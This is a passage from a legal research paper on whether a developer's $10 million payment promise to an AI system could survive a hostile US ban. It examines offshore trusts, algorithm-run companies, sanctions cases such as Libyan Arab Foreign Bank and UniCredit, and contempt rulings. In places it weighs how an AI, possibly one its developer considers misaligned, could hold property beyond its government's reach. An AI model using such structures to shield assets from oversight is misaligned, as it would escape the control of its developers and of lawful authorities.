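| 16 | Courts can apply their own overriding mandatory rules and, in exceptional cases, those of a closely connected country | A local ban would apply, and an American one might |
| 18 | Courts can disregard the convention where applying it would be manifestly incompatible with public policy | A last resort for a hostile court |

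Article 13 does not count the choice of law, the place of administration or the trustee's residence, which are the connections a developer can arrange by going to Cayman. Most American states have purpose trusts, so the trustee could argue that the article does not apply. An opponent would reply that American law generally has no purpose trust of unlimited duration. English courts would not have to settle the point, because Britain left Article 13 out of the statute that implements the convention.

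Britain has also declared that it will not apply the part of Article 16 on other countries' mandatory rules, so an English court could not use that article to enforce an American ban against the trust. A court in a country that had made no such declaration could do so in exceptional circumstances, and a case in which both the developer and the AI were American might well qualify. England is therefore safer for a trustee that expects American hostility.

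In the US states that have adopted it, the Uniform Trust Code serves some of the same purposes as the convention. As Galligan explains, a trust is validly created if it satisfies the law of a place where the trustee did business at the time, so the Cayman trust should meet this test. The settlor's chosen law also determines the meaning and effect of the trust's terms, unless it conflicts with a strong public policy of the place with the most significant relationship to the issue. For a Californian developer and an AI on American computers, that place would probably be California, so a trust governed by Cayman law faces much the same difficulty as a contract governed by English law.

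The convention covers fewer arrangements than a founder might expect. HCCH's note, the product of a five-year study, distinguishes arrangements structured like a trust from those that only serve the same purpose. A foundation that owns its assets as a legal person falls outside Article 2 because no trustee owns them. A contract that binds only the people who signed it is also outside it, which would exclude most simple escrow agreements. The note is guidance and does not bind judges.

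Exclusion need not seriously harm a foundation, since most courts could apply their separate rules for recognising foreign companies. But a court might put the foundation in the wrong legal category. The note describes a Canadian case, *Sommerer v The Queen*, in which the Tax Court treated an Austrian private foundation as a trust. The appeal court doubted this, partly because the foundation owned its property outright, much as a Canadian corporation would. The dispute was about tax, but courts could be similarly confused about who owns money that a foundation holds for an AI, and on what terms.

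### Companies run by software

A company might make it possible to do without a human trustee. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, put an algorithm in control of it and then withdraw. The company would still be a legal person, so the algorithm could use it to own property, make contracts and hire lawyers. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, thinks this is possible and dangerous, because such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime. He also argues that governments could not stop them:

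1. A company can register in one place and do business in another, and the law of the place of registration determines who may control it.
2. Governments earn money from registrations, so they compete to offer the fewest restrictions.
3. If one legislature bans control by software, founders can register elsewhere. An existing company can merge into a foreign one, sell it all its assets or, in many places, simply convert.
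4. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones to act against.

LoPucki supports the last step with an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

Bayern answered that legislatures could easily amend their company laws. LoPucki replies that competition would deter most of them from doing so, and that founders would avoid any that did. He seems to be right, since one permissive country is enough to supply companies to the rest of the world.

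A better reply draws on LoPucki's own concessions that a government can seize whatever a foreign company keeps in its territory, and can require the company to obey its rules as a condition of doing business there. Competition for registrations therefore protects the company's existence much better than its property. Even if the AI in the running example ran a company registered in the most permissive country, the AI's weights and computers would still be in the United States.

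Bank accounts are also harder to get than companies. In an earlier experiment that LoPucki describes, 17 of the 45 firms that gave valid replies would set up a company without independent proof of the owner's identity, but only two would also supply an anonymous bank account.

LoPucki thought a federal law requiring companies to disclose their owners had little chance, and cited a forecast that an earlier bill had a 1% chance of passing. But Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, which shows that a national government can override the states' competition for registrations. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States, so most American companies again do not have to tell the federal government who owns them.

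The AI's own developer is also a risk. Whoever has the weights can retrain the model, so the developer could turn the AI that runs the company into one that would give the money back. A human trustee is harder to alter in this way. The AI could write fixed spending rules into the company's software at the start, but then nobody could adapt them if circumstances changed.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a different kind of company, the "A-corp". AIs would run it, but identifiable humans, named in a register, would own it. It could hold property, make contracts and sue. Every official act would need a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The aim is to make someone accountable when an AI causes harm, and to give AIs property that they could lose by breaking the law.

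The A-corp would need new legislation and would protect an AI's assets less well than LoPucki's anonymous company. A hostile government could identify the owners and order them to close the company or take its money. But legislators have less reason to ban a company with known owners who can lose their investment, so the form might last longer where it existed.

An A-corp's property would also ultimately benefit its human owners, whereas the promise is supposed to benefit the AI. Making a purpose trust the owner could solve this, but the proposal requires identifiable human owners and so might not allow it. Without such a trust, an owner would have to promise the AI not to take the money, much as a proxy does under Nardo's scheme, and the AI could not enforce that promise.

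## Have foreign courts upheld obligations against a debtor's own government?

If the home state bans payment after the developer has signed the contract but before the money leaves, the trustee needs a court or tribunal abroad that will treat the debt as still due. English courts have done this for depositors and bondholders, in one case for almost $300 million. They have also excused debtors because of where the contract required payment or because of a clause it contained.

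### Foreign public law and foreign decrees

Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penal, tax or other public law. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), for example, the House of Lords would not let India claim tax from an English company in liquidation, even though the company owed it on the sale of its business in India. If Congress fined the Cayman trustee in the running example for accepting the $10 million, American officials could not expect to collect by suing in London or Singapore. Some countries have agreed by treaty to collect one another's taxes, so a punitive tax might be enforceable in more countries than a fine.

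A government's decree also does not normally transfer property outside its territory. After the revolution of 1958, Iraq confiscated the property of its dead king, Faisal II, and sued for the cash and shares he had kept in New York. The federal appeals court there rejected the claim in *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965). In *Republic of the Philippines v Maler Foundation* (2013), Singapore's Court of Appeal similarly declined to treat a Philippine forfeiture judgment as giving the state title to Marcos family money in a Singapore bank. But it left the money with the account holder, Philippine National Bank, which the Philippine courts could reach. A Cayman trustee with no American business would be a safer account holder.

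A home state can avoid this rule by taking over the company instead of its foreign property. In 1983 Spain expropriated the shares of Rumasa, a conglomerate whose founding family had moved valuable sherry trade marks to a Jersey company. In *Williams & Humbert v W & H Trade Marks* (1986), the House of Lords let a subsidiary under its new management sue to recover the marks, because Spain had already taken the shares in Spain and did not need an English court to complete the expropriation. A government that took over the California developer would likewise gain any power the developer had kept over the money in Singapore.

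### The frozen Libyan dollars

The strongest precedent for the trustee is *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust*, which the High Court in London decided in September 1987 (officially reported in 1989). Bankers Trust, a New York bank with a London branch, held two US dollar accounts for a Libyan state bank, an interest-bearing one in London and one in New York for everyday payments. *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts* explains that Bankers Trust had to check the New York balance at 2 p.m. each day and move anything above $500,000 to London, in multiples of $100,000.

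On 8 January 1986, at 4:10 p.m., President Reagan froze Libyan government property held by Americans, expressly including their overseas branches. Britain imposed no freeze. The London account then held about $131.5 million. Another $161.4 million should have left New York at 2 p.m. that day, but Bankers Trust had not sent it. American officials had begun pressuring the bank the day before. According to Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co*, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked Bankers Trust's chairman to report any unusual Libyan transfers.

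The Libyan bank demanded its money in April 1986 and sued in London when Bankers Trust refused. The judge, Christopher Staughton, concluded that English law governed the London account, although New York law probably governed other parts of the arrangement. An American order could not cancel a debt governed by English law, and it could excuse Bankers Trust from paying only if payment necessarily involved an illegal act in the United States.

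Bankers Trust argued that it did, because of the way banks move dollars. *Freezer Burn*, a law journal article on such freezes, gives the example of IBM paying British Airways from a dollar account at Barclays in London. Barclays asks its correspondent bank in the United States to make the payment. The correspondent uses CHIPS, an electronic clearing system in New York, to credit the American office of British Airways' bank. Even a payment between two London accounts can therefore depend on banks in New York.

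Staughton rejected the argument because a depositor has a "fundamental" right to demand cash, and the contract did not remove that right. The Libyan bank had said it would accept cash. He added that Bankers Trust could also have paid in sterling. The freeze therefore did not excuse Bankers Trust from paying the $131.5 million. It was also liable for the $161.4 million because it had broken its contract before the freeze began.

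Bankers Trust was preparing an appeal when the US Treasury gave it a licence to pay on 9 October 1987 (MEES, *US Allows Bankers Trust to Repay Libya*, 1987), so it never had to choose between the English court and its own government. President Reagan told Congress in a letter that the licence released about $292 million and covered only that lawsuit (Reagan Library, 1988). The case is good evidence that an English court will order payment despite an American ban, but much weaker evidence that an American company will pay while the ban is in force.

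In a second Libyan claim, against another New York bank, Manufacturers Hanover, a different judge in effect followed Staughton, according to Ellinger's *Banks and Extra-Territorial Orders*. American courts have also enforced a debt that a foreign government had blocked. According to a US Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, a Singapore subsidiary of Wells Fargo had deposited $2 million with Citibank's Manila branch, and the two sides cleared the deposit through New York, like most such transactions. The Philippines then restricted repayment. After a long dispute, the federal appeals court in New York held in 1991 that Citibank had to pay from its assets outside the Philippines.

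### Payment that is illegal where it is due

The main limit on this protection comes from *Ralli Brothers v Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920). English merchants had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona and had agreed to pay part of the freight there. Spain then capped freight charges on jute. The merchants paid up to the cap, and the shipowner sued in England for the rest. Although English law governed the contract, the Court of Appeal rejected the claim because payment above the cap had become illegal in Spain, where it was due.

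Later courts have kept this exception narrow. In *Celestial v UniCredit* (2024), the Court of Appeal distinguished the performance a contract requires from steps that only prepare for it. A debtor is not excused if only a preparatory step has become illegal elsewhere. If the home state issues licences, the debtor must also make reasonable efforts to get one, or prove that the authorities would have refused. UniCredit had asked American officials for permission mainly to receive money from a Russian bank, and the court held that this was not a proper attempt to get permission to pay its own creditors.

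A 2025 High Court decision limited the exception further. The judge held that it covers foreign legislation and regulations but not foreign court orders, which fall under separate English rules for recognising judgments. He also held that a debtor cannot rely on a new prohibition if it could have paid earlier, according to 3VB's *Limits to Ralli Bros rule confirmed in letter of credit dispute*. The bank in that case had had more than two years to pay. A developer that put off a payment until Congress banned it would therefore be in a weak position, which is a good reason to write firm payment dates into the contract.

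In *Regazzoni v Sethia* (1958), the House of Lords refused to enforce a contract because English courts will not help people carry out a plan to break a friendly country's law on its own territory. An English company had agreed to sell jute bags for delivery in Genoa, but both sides knew that the bags would come from India and go on to South Africa, in breach of an Indian export ban. A contract signed after an American ban would probably fail for the same reason if it required staff in California to send the money illegally. That reason does not apply to a contract signed before the ban, because there was no such law to break when the parties signed.

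Under Article 9(3) of the European Union's Rome I Regulation, a court may give effect to another country's overriding mandatory rules if the contract has to be performed there and those rules make performance unlawful. The court must consider the purpose of the rules and the consequences of applying them. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), Greece had cut the pay of a teacher it employed at a Greek school in Germany. The EU's Court of Justice held that German courts could not apply the Greek statutes as legal rules, because the teacher worked in Germany, but could take them into account as facts to the extent that German law allowed.

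English courts treat *Ralli Brothers* as part of English contract law, so they do not regard Article 9(3) as limiting it. London arbitrators applying English law would presumably follow it too. *EuroChem v Société Générale* (2025) has put in dispute how far they could go beyond it. A Russian fertiliser company and its Swiss parent demanded €212 million from two European banks under guarantees governed by English law. EU sanctions forbade payment, but British sanctions did not apply. The High Court held that the banks did not have to pay, because they were required to perform in France and Italy, where payment was illegal.

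The judge added that he would have refused to enforce the guarantees even if payment had been due in Russia. In his view, a sufficiently serious breach of an important foreign law could make enforcement contrary to English public policy, and the banks' staff had faced possible imprisonment at home. Ostendorf (2025), in *Foreign illegality and English courts*, objects that this second ground has little support in earlier cases and is hard to reconcile with *Celestial*. He seems to be right, since a general exception for serious foreign laws would make the place of performance much less important. But a developer facing an American ban would certainly cite the decision.

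All these cases concern foreign prohibitions. If Britain had its own ban, an English court would apply it. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court held in the UniCredit litigation that British sanctions had suspended the bank's duty to pay, even though that duty predated the sanctions (Quinn Emanuel, *UniCredit v Constitution and Celestial*).

### A contract can give the protection away

The contract itself may also excuse a debtor. In *Lamesa v Cynergy* (2020), Cynergy, a British bank, had borrowed £30 million from a Cypriot company indirectly owned by the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg. The United States then put Vekselberg on its sanctions list. American law did not forbid Cynergy to pay interest in sterling in London, but it exposed foreign banks to "secondary sanctions" if they carried out significant transactions for people on the list.

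The loan agreement excused Cynergy from paying if it withheld the money "in order to comply with any mandatory provision of law". Lamesa argued that nothing in American law required Cynergy to withhold it. *Court of Appeal Excuses Non-Payment Arising From Secondary Sanctions Concerns* (Claypoole, Perks and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Court of Appeal ruled for Cynergy, as the High Court had, but for different reasons. It held that the threat of sanctions was enough to excuse payment under this standard wording. *UK Court of Appeal Says Risk of U.S. Secondary Sanctions Is a Mandatory Provision of Law* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2020) reports that one judge had reservations about how much risk should excuse a debtor.

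Without the clause, Cynergy would have had little defence, because payment was legal in London. A developer that insisted on the same wording in its promise to an AI would therefore remove much of the protection English law gave the trustee. The trustee should ask for a clause limited to the law of the place of payment, or for no such clause. Even the wider clause only delays payment. Martin and Rathbone, in *English Court of Appeal decision US secondary sanctions are a mandatory provision*, advise debtors to set the money aside because the duty to pay may return at short notice. For an AI, a long enough delay could make the money useless.

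### Gold clauses and the hostile state's own law

Foreign courts offer much less protection when the hostile state's own law governs the contract. In 1917, the British government borrowed $250 million in New York by selling bonds. It promised to repay investors either in New York in gold coin of the 1917 standard or in London in sterling at a fixed exchange rate. In 1933, Congress barred creditors from enforcing gold clauses and let debtors pay the same number of dollars, even though the dollar had lost, or was about to lose, about 41% of its value in gold.

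When bondholders sued in London, the House of Lords held in *R v International Trustee* (1937) that American law governed the bonds, so the investors received no more than the nominal amount. Fox explains in *State Finance, Monetary Sovereignty, and the First World War* that one of the judges, Lord Maugham, relied heavily on the events of 1917. Britain had badly needed American money and, in his view, had to accept it on whatever terms the US government wanted, including American law. The bondholders gained nothing by suing in another country, because the English court applied the act of Congress as part of the law of the contract.

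The same court reached the opposite result in a Canadian case the next year. Canada had passed a similar law in 1937, and the New Brunswick Railway wanted to use it to repay 992 bonds of £100 each at their nominal value. The House of Lords held that the Canadian law did not apply and that the railway owed the gold value in England, according to a newspaper dispatch in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive.

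A promise to an AI governed by California law would be vulnerable to changes in that law, as the 1917 bonds were to changes in their governing law. If California banned such promises, including existing ones, London arbitrators would have to begin with a contract that was unenforceable under its governing law. Choosing English law would avoid this problem, though Parliament could still change English law.

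### What Greek bonds were worth

Government bonds provide the best measured evidence of what foreign law is worth. In 2012 Greece carried out the largest government debt restructuring in history, covering about €205 billion of privately held debt. About 86% of privately held Greek bonds were under Greek law (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). On 23 February, the Greek parliament retroactively added collective action clauses to those bonds, which let a large majority of investors bind the rest. Investors holding more than 66% of the Greek-law debt accepted the government's offer, and the others had to take the same terms. Those terms cut the bonds' principal by 53.5% and their present value by about 65%.

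The Greek parliament could not rewrite bonds under foreign law. Investors refused the exchange offer for more than half of the Greek bonds under English, Swiss and Japanese law, and Greece kept paying these bonds in full and on time, according to Chamon, Schumacher and Trebesch (2018), in *Foreign-Law Bonds*. Their face value was €6.4 billion, only about 3% of the debt that Greece exchanged. No foreign court had to order the payments, and Greece might not have made them if the sum had been ten times larger. Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati (2013), in *The Greek Debt Restructuring*, criticised Greece's "very generous treatment of holdout creditors" for making later restructurings in Europe harder.

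Chamon and colleagues also measured how much investors would pay for this protection. They collected daily prices from January 2006 to September 2013 for 79 foreign-law bonds from eight eurozone countries. Because governments almost never issue two bonds that differ only in their governing law, they calculated the yield each bond would have had under domestic law. They started from the yields on the same government's domestic bonds of similar maturity, then adjusted for currency using the yields of governments they treated as free of default risk. The premium is this calculated yield minus the actual one, so a positive premium means the government borrowed more cheaply under foreign law.

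| Annual cost of insuring the government's debt against default | Average foreign-law premium, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | −0.17 |
| 3–5% | −0.23 |
| 5–7% | −0.02 |
| 7–10% | 0.60 |
| Above 10% | 3.64 |

In calm times, these governments paid slightly more to borrow under foreign law, probably because the foreign-law bonds were harder to trade. Foreign law became valuable when default was close, with the premium rising above 10 percentage points in Greece and, at times, above 5 in Portugal. Across all eight countries, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of default was associated with a premium about 0.2 percentage points higher. For Greece alone, the increase was more than twice as large.

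The paper includes a simple formula for the difference in price between a foreign-law bond and a domestic one, as a share of face value:

Price difference = *p* × (1 − *δ*) × *π* − *L*

Here *p* is the probability of default, *δ* the share that investors recover after a default, *π* the probability that a default spares foreign-law bonds, and *L* the extra cost of holding a bond that is harder to trade. If *p* is 30%, *δ* is 40% and *π* is 50%, foreign law adds 9 cents per euro before the trading cost. If *p* is 2%, it adds 0.6 cents, which a small trading cost can cancel. Similarly, if a ban is unlikely, even a very strong foreign arrangement adds little to a promise to an AI and may cost more than it is worth.

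The researchers could also infer *π* from prices. Investors' implied estimate rose above 20% in 2011–12 for the four most vulnerable countries (Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain). Greece then spared more than half of its foreign-law bonds, so investors may have underestimated the protection. The other three countries never defaulted, so nobody can check the estimates for them.

These results measure what investors expected and do not directly measure what courts would do. They also depend heavily on Greece, which supplied only six of the bonds in the main regressions. In Italy, the premium was slightly lower when default risk was higher, although daily changes in the two moved together as the researchers expected.

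### Why an AI should not expect to be treated like a bondholder

Greece was both the debtor and the government that changed the law, and it never forbade itself to pay the foreign-law bonds. The California developer would be a private company banned from paying, and its managers could face fines or prison if it paid. Bankers Trust is a closer comparison in this respect, and it got a licence to pay.

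Governments also need to borrow again, so Greece had some reason to keep investors' trust. But a government that wanted to stop payments to AIs might be pleased if nobody trusted such promises afterwards. A developer might care about its reputation with later models, but it could not change a statute that stopped the payments.

Bondholders had other advantages. They could sell their bonds to specialist funds willing to sue for years, and a large industry wanted London to remain a safe place for debt. The trustee of a single $10 million promise would have no such market for its claim, and legal fees might use up much of the money. The trustee would also be asking foreign judges to help an AI system that its own developer thinks may be misaligned. Judges who disliked Greece's treatment of its creditors might be far more sympathetic to an American safety law.

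### Changing the bank, the currency and the place of payment

In the running example, the contract requires the developer to pay US$10 million to the trustee's bank in Singapore. Suppose Congress bans the payment after the parties sign, Britain and Singapore have no such ban, and the contract has no clause like the one in *Lamesa*. Each row of the table changes one feature of the example.

| Payment the contract requires | Is the debt still due under English law? |
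|---|---|
| US dollars to a Singapore bank | Probably, but the developer can argue that the payment has to clear in New York |
| US dollars to the Singapore branch of an American bank | The same, but the bank may refuse to release the money afterwards |
| Singapore dollars to a Singapore bank | Yes, with a stronger case for the trustee |
| US dollars to a bank in New York | No, for as long as the ban lasts |

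In the original version, payment is due in Singapore because the trustee receives the money there. The developer's managers would give instructions in California, but that should count only as preparation. The currency is the weak point. *Celestial* also involved transfers of US dollars to particular accounts, and the Court of Appeal doubted that cash or another currency would have satisfied the contracts. It left open whether an American correspondent bank had to take part, and whether the bank's role would count as performance in the United States. If the answer to both questions is yes, the developer has an excuse even though the money is due in Singapore.

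Moving the account to an American bank's Singapore branch would not change the place of payment, but the bank would be subject to American law, as Bankers Trust was, and might have to freeze the deposit on arrival. A Singaporean bank might also refuse the money to protect its business in the United States, but it would be choosing to do so. If an American bank froze the deposit, the trustee could sue in Singapore and cite Staughton's decision, which Singapore's courts could follow but would not have to. The Libyan bank waited 21 months from the freeze to the licence.

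Payment in Singapore dollars would remove most of the argument about clearing, because banks can settle such payments in Singapore. The contract could still set the amount as the equivalent of US$10 million on the day of payment, to spare the trustee the exchange-rate risk. If the parties preferred US dollars, they could let the trustee demand Singapore dollars or cash instead. The clause should state this option expressly, since the Libyan bank won largely because nothing in its contract ruled out cash.

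If the developer had to pay into an account in New York, the rule in *Ralli Brothers* would excuse the developer from paying, even if English law governed the contract and arbitrators heard the case in London. The developer would still have to apply for a licence if the ban allowed for one. An account in London would be about as safe as one in Singapore under present law. In either place, the contract should not require the trustee to present its demand in California, because in *EuroChem*, which concerned guarantees payable on demand, the court treated the place of payment as the place where the creditor had to make the demand.

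The second ground in *EuroChem* would be harder to avoid by redrafting. If English judges or London arbitrators accept it, the developer could argue that paying would send its managers to prison in the United States, wherever the money was due and whatever the currency. The trustee's best answer would be that the English court ordered Bankers Trust to pay even though it was also under a legal ban at home.

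## What can a home court do through people and property within its reach?

A firewall statute can stop Cook Islands courts from enforcing an American judgment, but it offers little protection to a person who lives in California. A judge who has no power over a foreign trustee or a Singapore bank can still issue a repatriation order, which requires someone in the United States to bring the money back. The judge can hold anyone who disobeys in civil contempt and fine or jail them until they comply.

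The usual defence is impossibility, because a judge should not jail people for failing to do something they cannot do. Duress clauses in trusts are meant to create this defence in advance by cutting off the settlor's powers as soon as a court issues an order. The defence works only if the judge believes the settlor has really lost those powers.

### How the Andersons lost their defence

Michael and Denyse Anderson ran a company that sold shares in late-night television advertising. Investors paid $5,000 a unit and expected a profit of about 50% within 90 days. The venture was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. According to the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), the Andersons' company may have raised $13 million or more and kept about $6.3 million in commissions. The couple had set up a Cook Islands trust in July 1995, with themselves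 and AsiaCiti, a licensed local company, as trustees, and their commissions went into it.

The dispute over the trust took up most of 1998:

1. On 23 April, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in Nevada. The judge ordered the Andersons to bring back all foreign assets that they held or controlled, or that others held for their benefit.
2. On 12 May, the Andersons faxed AsiaCiti and told it to return the money. AsiaCiti replied that the court's order was an "event of duress", removed them as trustees and refused.
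3. On 4 June, the judge found them in contempt but gave them time to comply. They tried to appoint their children as trustees, and AsiaCiti removed the children too.
4. On 17 June, the judge concluded that they still controlled the trust and sent them to jail.
5. On 22 December, the judge ordered their release, although they were still in contempt.

To have the Andersons held in contempt, the FTC had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they had violated a specific order. It did so easily, because the money was still abroad. The Andersons then had to show "categorically and in detail" why they could not comply.

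The Andersons' plea of impossibility failed because they were also the trust's protectors. Under the deed, a court order counted as duress only if the protector thought it threatened the trust's property, and the protector's written certificate was conclusive. The Andersons could therefore have told AsiaCiti that there was no duress. They could also appoint new trustees, and they had earlier obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay their taxes. They had not mentioned that they were protectors when they pleaded impossibility. When the FTC told the judge, the Andersons immediately tried to resign as protectors, which the appeals court took as a sign that they knew how much power they had.

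The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in June 1999. It doubted that the Andersons would have been excused even if they really had been unable to comply, since their trust was designed to make compliance impossible, but it left that question for a later case. That open question would matter to the Californian developer in the running example.

### What became of the money

The American judgment describes no Cook Islands court ruling like the one Grammatikova and Konstantinidou rely on to call the case a success for the trust. The refusal it describes came from AsiaCiti, a private company. If a Cook Islands judge upheld the duress clause, that happened in separate proceedings.

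Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis* reports that the FTC separately sued the trustee in the Cook Islands and that the case ended in December 2002, when the trustee turned over $1.2 million. That is less than a fifth of the estimated commissions and under 5% of the $26.6 million judgment against the Andersons, which still stands. Harris, another asset-protection lawyer, says in *FTC v. Affordable Media* that the trust's assets were never recovered, which is hard to reconcile with that payment. It is also unclear how much the trust still held by 2002, so the rest of the money was not necessarily safe.

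Grammatikova and Konstantinidou correctly note that the trustee resisted the American order for years. But the case does not support their claim that no single person can take control of such a trust, because the deed gave the Andersons that power. Their other example, *re Cork*, fits their argument better. The trust survived, but Cork lost his discharge, the court order that frees a bankrupt from old debts, because he had made transfers late and kept control. In both cases the court acted against the settlor when it could not easily reach the trust.

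### Impossibility of one's own making

Stephan Lawrence put about $7 million into an offshore trust in January 1991, two months before he lost an arbitration that left him owing $20.4 million. He and his trustees then kept changing the terms. A 1993 amendment suspended his powers if he acted under duress, and a 1995 amendment made him an "excluded person" who could not be a beneficiary. But he kept the power to appoint trustees, who could make him a beneficiary again.

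Lawrence filed for bankruptcy in 1997. The trust documents chose the law of Mauritius, but the bankruptcy court applied Florida law and held that the trust's assets belonged to his creditors. In 1999 it ordered him to hand them over. When he didn't, the judge ordered his imprisonment and fined him $10,000 a day, enough to exceed the trust's original value in less than two years.

Lawrence argued that he had appointed the official handling his bankruptcy as the new trustee, and that the existing trustees had not responded. In *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit rejected this defence because he must have known that the existing trustees would ignore an appointment made under pressure from a court. It added that even if he really could not comply, this would not excuse him, because he had created the impossibility himself. Lawrence objected that he had created it before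 the case began, but the court answered that he had set up the trust to avoid an arbitration award he saw coming.

The Eleventh Circuit also reminded the lower courts that civil contempt exists to make people comply. If a judge becomes convinced that a prisoner will never give in, jail has become a punishment and the prisoner must go free. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that a judge released Lawrence on this ground in December 2006, after about six and a quarter years in federal prison.

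### Settlors who stayed out of jail

In *United States v. Grant* (2008), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold Arline Grant in contempt. The government wanted tens of millions of dollars in unpaid taxes, and the family's money was in offshore trusts set up in the early 1980s. Grant asked the trustees to return the money, but they refused, and the judge accepted that she could do no more. She was still a beneficiary, so the case is an imperfect example of a settlor who had given everything up.

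The Asset Protection News' *Contempt of Court* (2014) gives another example, a Mr Bellinger who had personally guaranteed a company's bank loan in 2006. It argues that nobody goes to jail over an offshore trust that is "competently prepared and properly implemented". The newsletter comes from a firm that works in asset protection, so it has a reason to emphasise the successes.

The results depended much more on what the settlors could still do, and on whether judges believed them, than on which country's law governed the trusts. Alper Law's *The Impossibility Defense in Offshore Trust Cases* attributes the Andersons' failure to their power to act as protectors, and contrasts them with a protector who can only veto the trustee's decisions. A judge can't use a veto to force the trustee to send money home.

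This solution suits a debtor, who is content for the money to stay where it is, but an AI needs the trustee to spend it. Even if a protector in California had only a veto, a judge could order the protector to block every payment, and the trust would keep its $10 million while the AI got nothing. So nobody within the home state's reach should have a veto, unless the deed cancels it automatically when a court tries to control how it is used.

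### Russia's exclusive jurisdiction

A legislature can also direct its courts to use this power against foreign proceedings. Russia did so in 2020, when it added Articles 248.1 and 248.2 to the code that governs its commercial courts. As the UK Supreme Court's *UniCredit Bank GmbH v RusChemAlliance LLC* (2024) explains, Article 248.1 gives those courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes between Russian and foreign parties that arise from foreign sanctions. It also makes agreements to arbitrate such disputes abroad inoperable. Under Article 248.2, a Russian party affected by sanctions can ask for an anti-suit injunction, an order forbidding its opponent to start or continue a case elsewhere. Yang's *Supreme Court reaffirms pro arbitration stance in UniCredit Bank GmbH v RusChemAlliance* (2024) notes that anyone who disobeys the injunction may face serious penalties.

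UniCredit's German bank issued seven bonds to RusChemAlliance, a Russian company part-owned by Gazprom. The bank promised to pay if two German contractors failed to carry out contracts for gas plants worth about €10 billion. Like the promise in the running example, the bonds were governed by English law and provided for arbitration in a foreign city, here Paris. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the contractors stopped work and kept about €2 billion in advance payments, citing European Union sanctions. UniCredit refused to pay on the bonds for the same reason. In August 2023, RusChemAlliance sued the bank in St Petersburg for €448 million.

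UniCredit asked the English courts to stop the Russian case. The Court of Appeal ordered RusChemAlliance to drop it in January 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the order that April. England was a proper place to seek an injunction, even though any arbitration would take place in Paris, because French courts had no power to grant one. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, an order from arbitrators would have had "no coercive force", since arbitrators cannot punish contempt. The trustee in the running example would have the same difficulty if the developer sued in California to escape its promise. The London arbitrators could order the developer to stop, but the trustee would need the High Court to threaten it with fines.

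### Why UniCredit gave up its injunction

RusChemAlliance had told the English courts that the final injunction would bind it. After losing in the Supreme Court, it dismissed its English solicitors and returned to court in St Petersburg. According to reports cited by the law firm Ashurst, the Russian court had by then frozen assets that UniCredit held in Russia. On 28 December 2024, the court ordered UniCredit to stop pursuing the dispute abroad and to take "all measures within its control" to cancel the English injunction. If UniCredit disobeyed, it would owe RusChemAlliance a penalty of €250 million.

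UniCredit could have asked the English courts to punish RusChemAlliance for contempt, but the company had no assets outside Russia and its officers did not travel. The bank also had a business in Russia to lose, so it asked the Court of Appeal to lift the injunction it had won.

In *UniCredit Bank GmbH v RusChemAlliance LLC* (2025), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales agreed to remove the orders against RusChemAlliance but kept the ruling that English courts had jurisdiction. The judges accepted that Russia had in one sense coerced UniCredit, but thought that a major bank could judge its own commercial interests. They also distinguished pressure on the bank from pressure on the English court, and noted that English anti-suit injunctions are coercive too. Deutsche Bank had already abandoned a similar injunction, and Commerzbank had applied to do the same. EAPIL Blog's *UniCredit Saga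 Ends with Banks Losing Jurisdictional Battle* (2025) calls the result a "clear and ultimate defeat" for the banks.

Russian courts also took money. Five German banks, including UniCredit's, lost €1.11 billion over the project, according to a newspaper's calculation cited in Knauth's *Banken wollen Russland-Garantien von Linde zurück* (2026). Several are now suing Linde, the industrial gas company behind the project, to get the money back. In November 2026, a Russian appeal court upheld an award of €2.9 million to RusChemAlliance against a Commerzbank subsidiary, according to ПРАЙМ's *Суд поддержал взыскание 2,9 миллиона евро с "дочки" Commerzbank* (2026).

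Russian courts do not apply the law to every dispute with a foreign bank. Коммерсантъ's *«Нижнекамскнефтехим» отправили судиться с немецким банком в Лондон* (2026) reports that a Russian court refused to hear a petrochemical company's claim against a German bank, citing the contract's arbitration clause and finding no basis for Russian jurisdiction.

Judgments obtained under the law are also much less useful abroad. The fertiliser group EuroChem won 171 billion roubles in Russia from the Italian engineering company Tecnimont and tried to freeze Tecnimont's assets in India. The Bombay High Court refused, partly because the contract had an arbitration clause, according to Коммерсантъ's *Бомбейский аргумент* (2026). Law360's *Italian Engineer Wins Order Blocking 'Vexatious' Russian Case* reports that another court ordered a EuroChem subsidiary not to enforce a $1.19 billion judgment in Russia.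 As with RusChemAlliance, the order has force only if the subsidiary has people or property that the court can reach.

### Who would play UniCredit's part?

A California developer unwilling to keep its promise would be in a position like RusChemAlliance's. It could ask an American judge to declare the promise void and forbid the trustee to continue the London arbitration. A trustee with an American office or American clients might give in, as UniCredit did, while one with no ties to the United States could carry on. But the developer would be easier to punish abroad than RusChemAlliance was. If it had a London office and European customers, a High Court injunction would threaten property it wanted to keep.

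A willing developer would be in a position closer to UniCredit's, because its own government could force it to act against an arrangement it preferred. An American judge could order it to take every available step to undo the promise, including asking the London arbitrators or a Cayman court to release the money. The English judges granted UniCredit's request even though they knew about the Russian penalty, which should worry anyone relying on foreign courts to ignore requests made under pressure.

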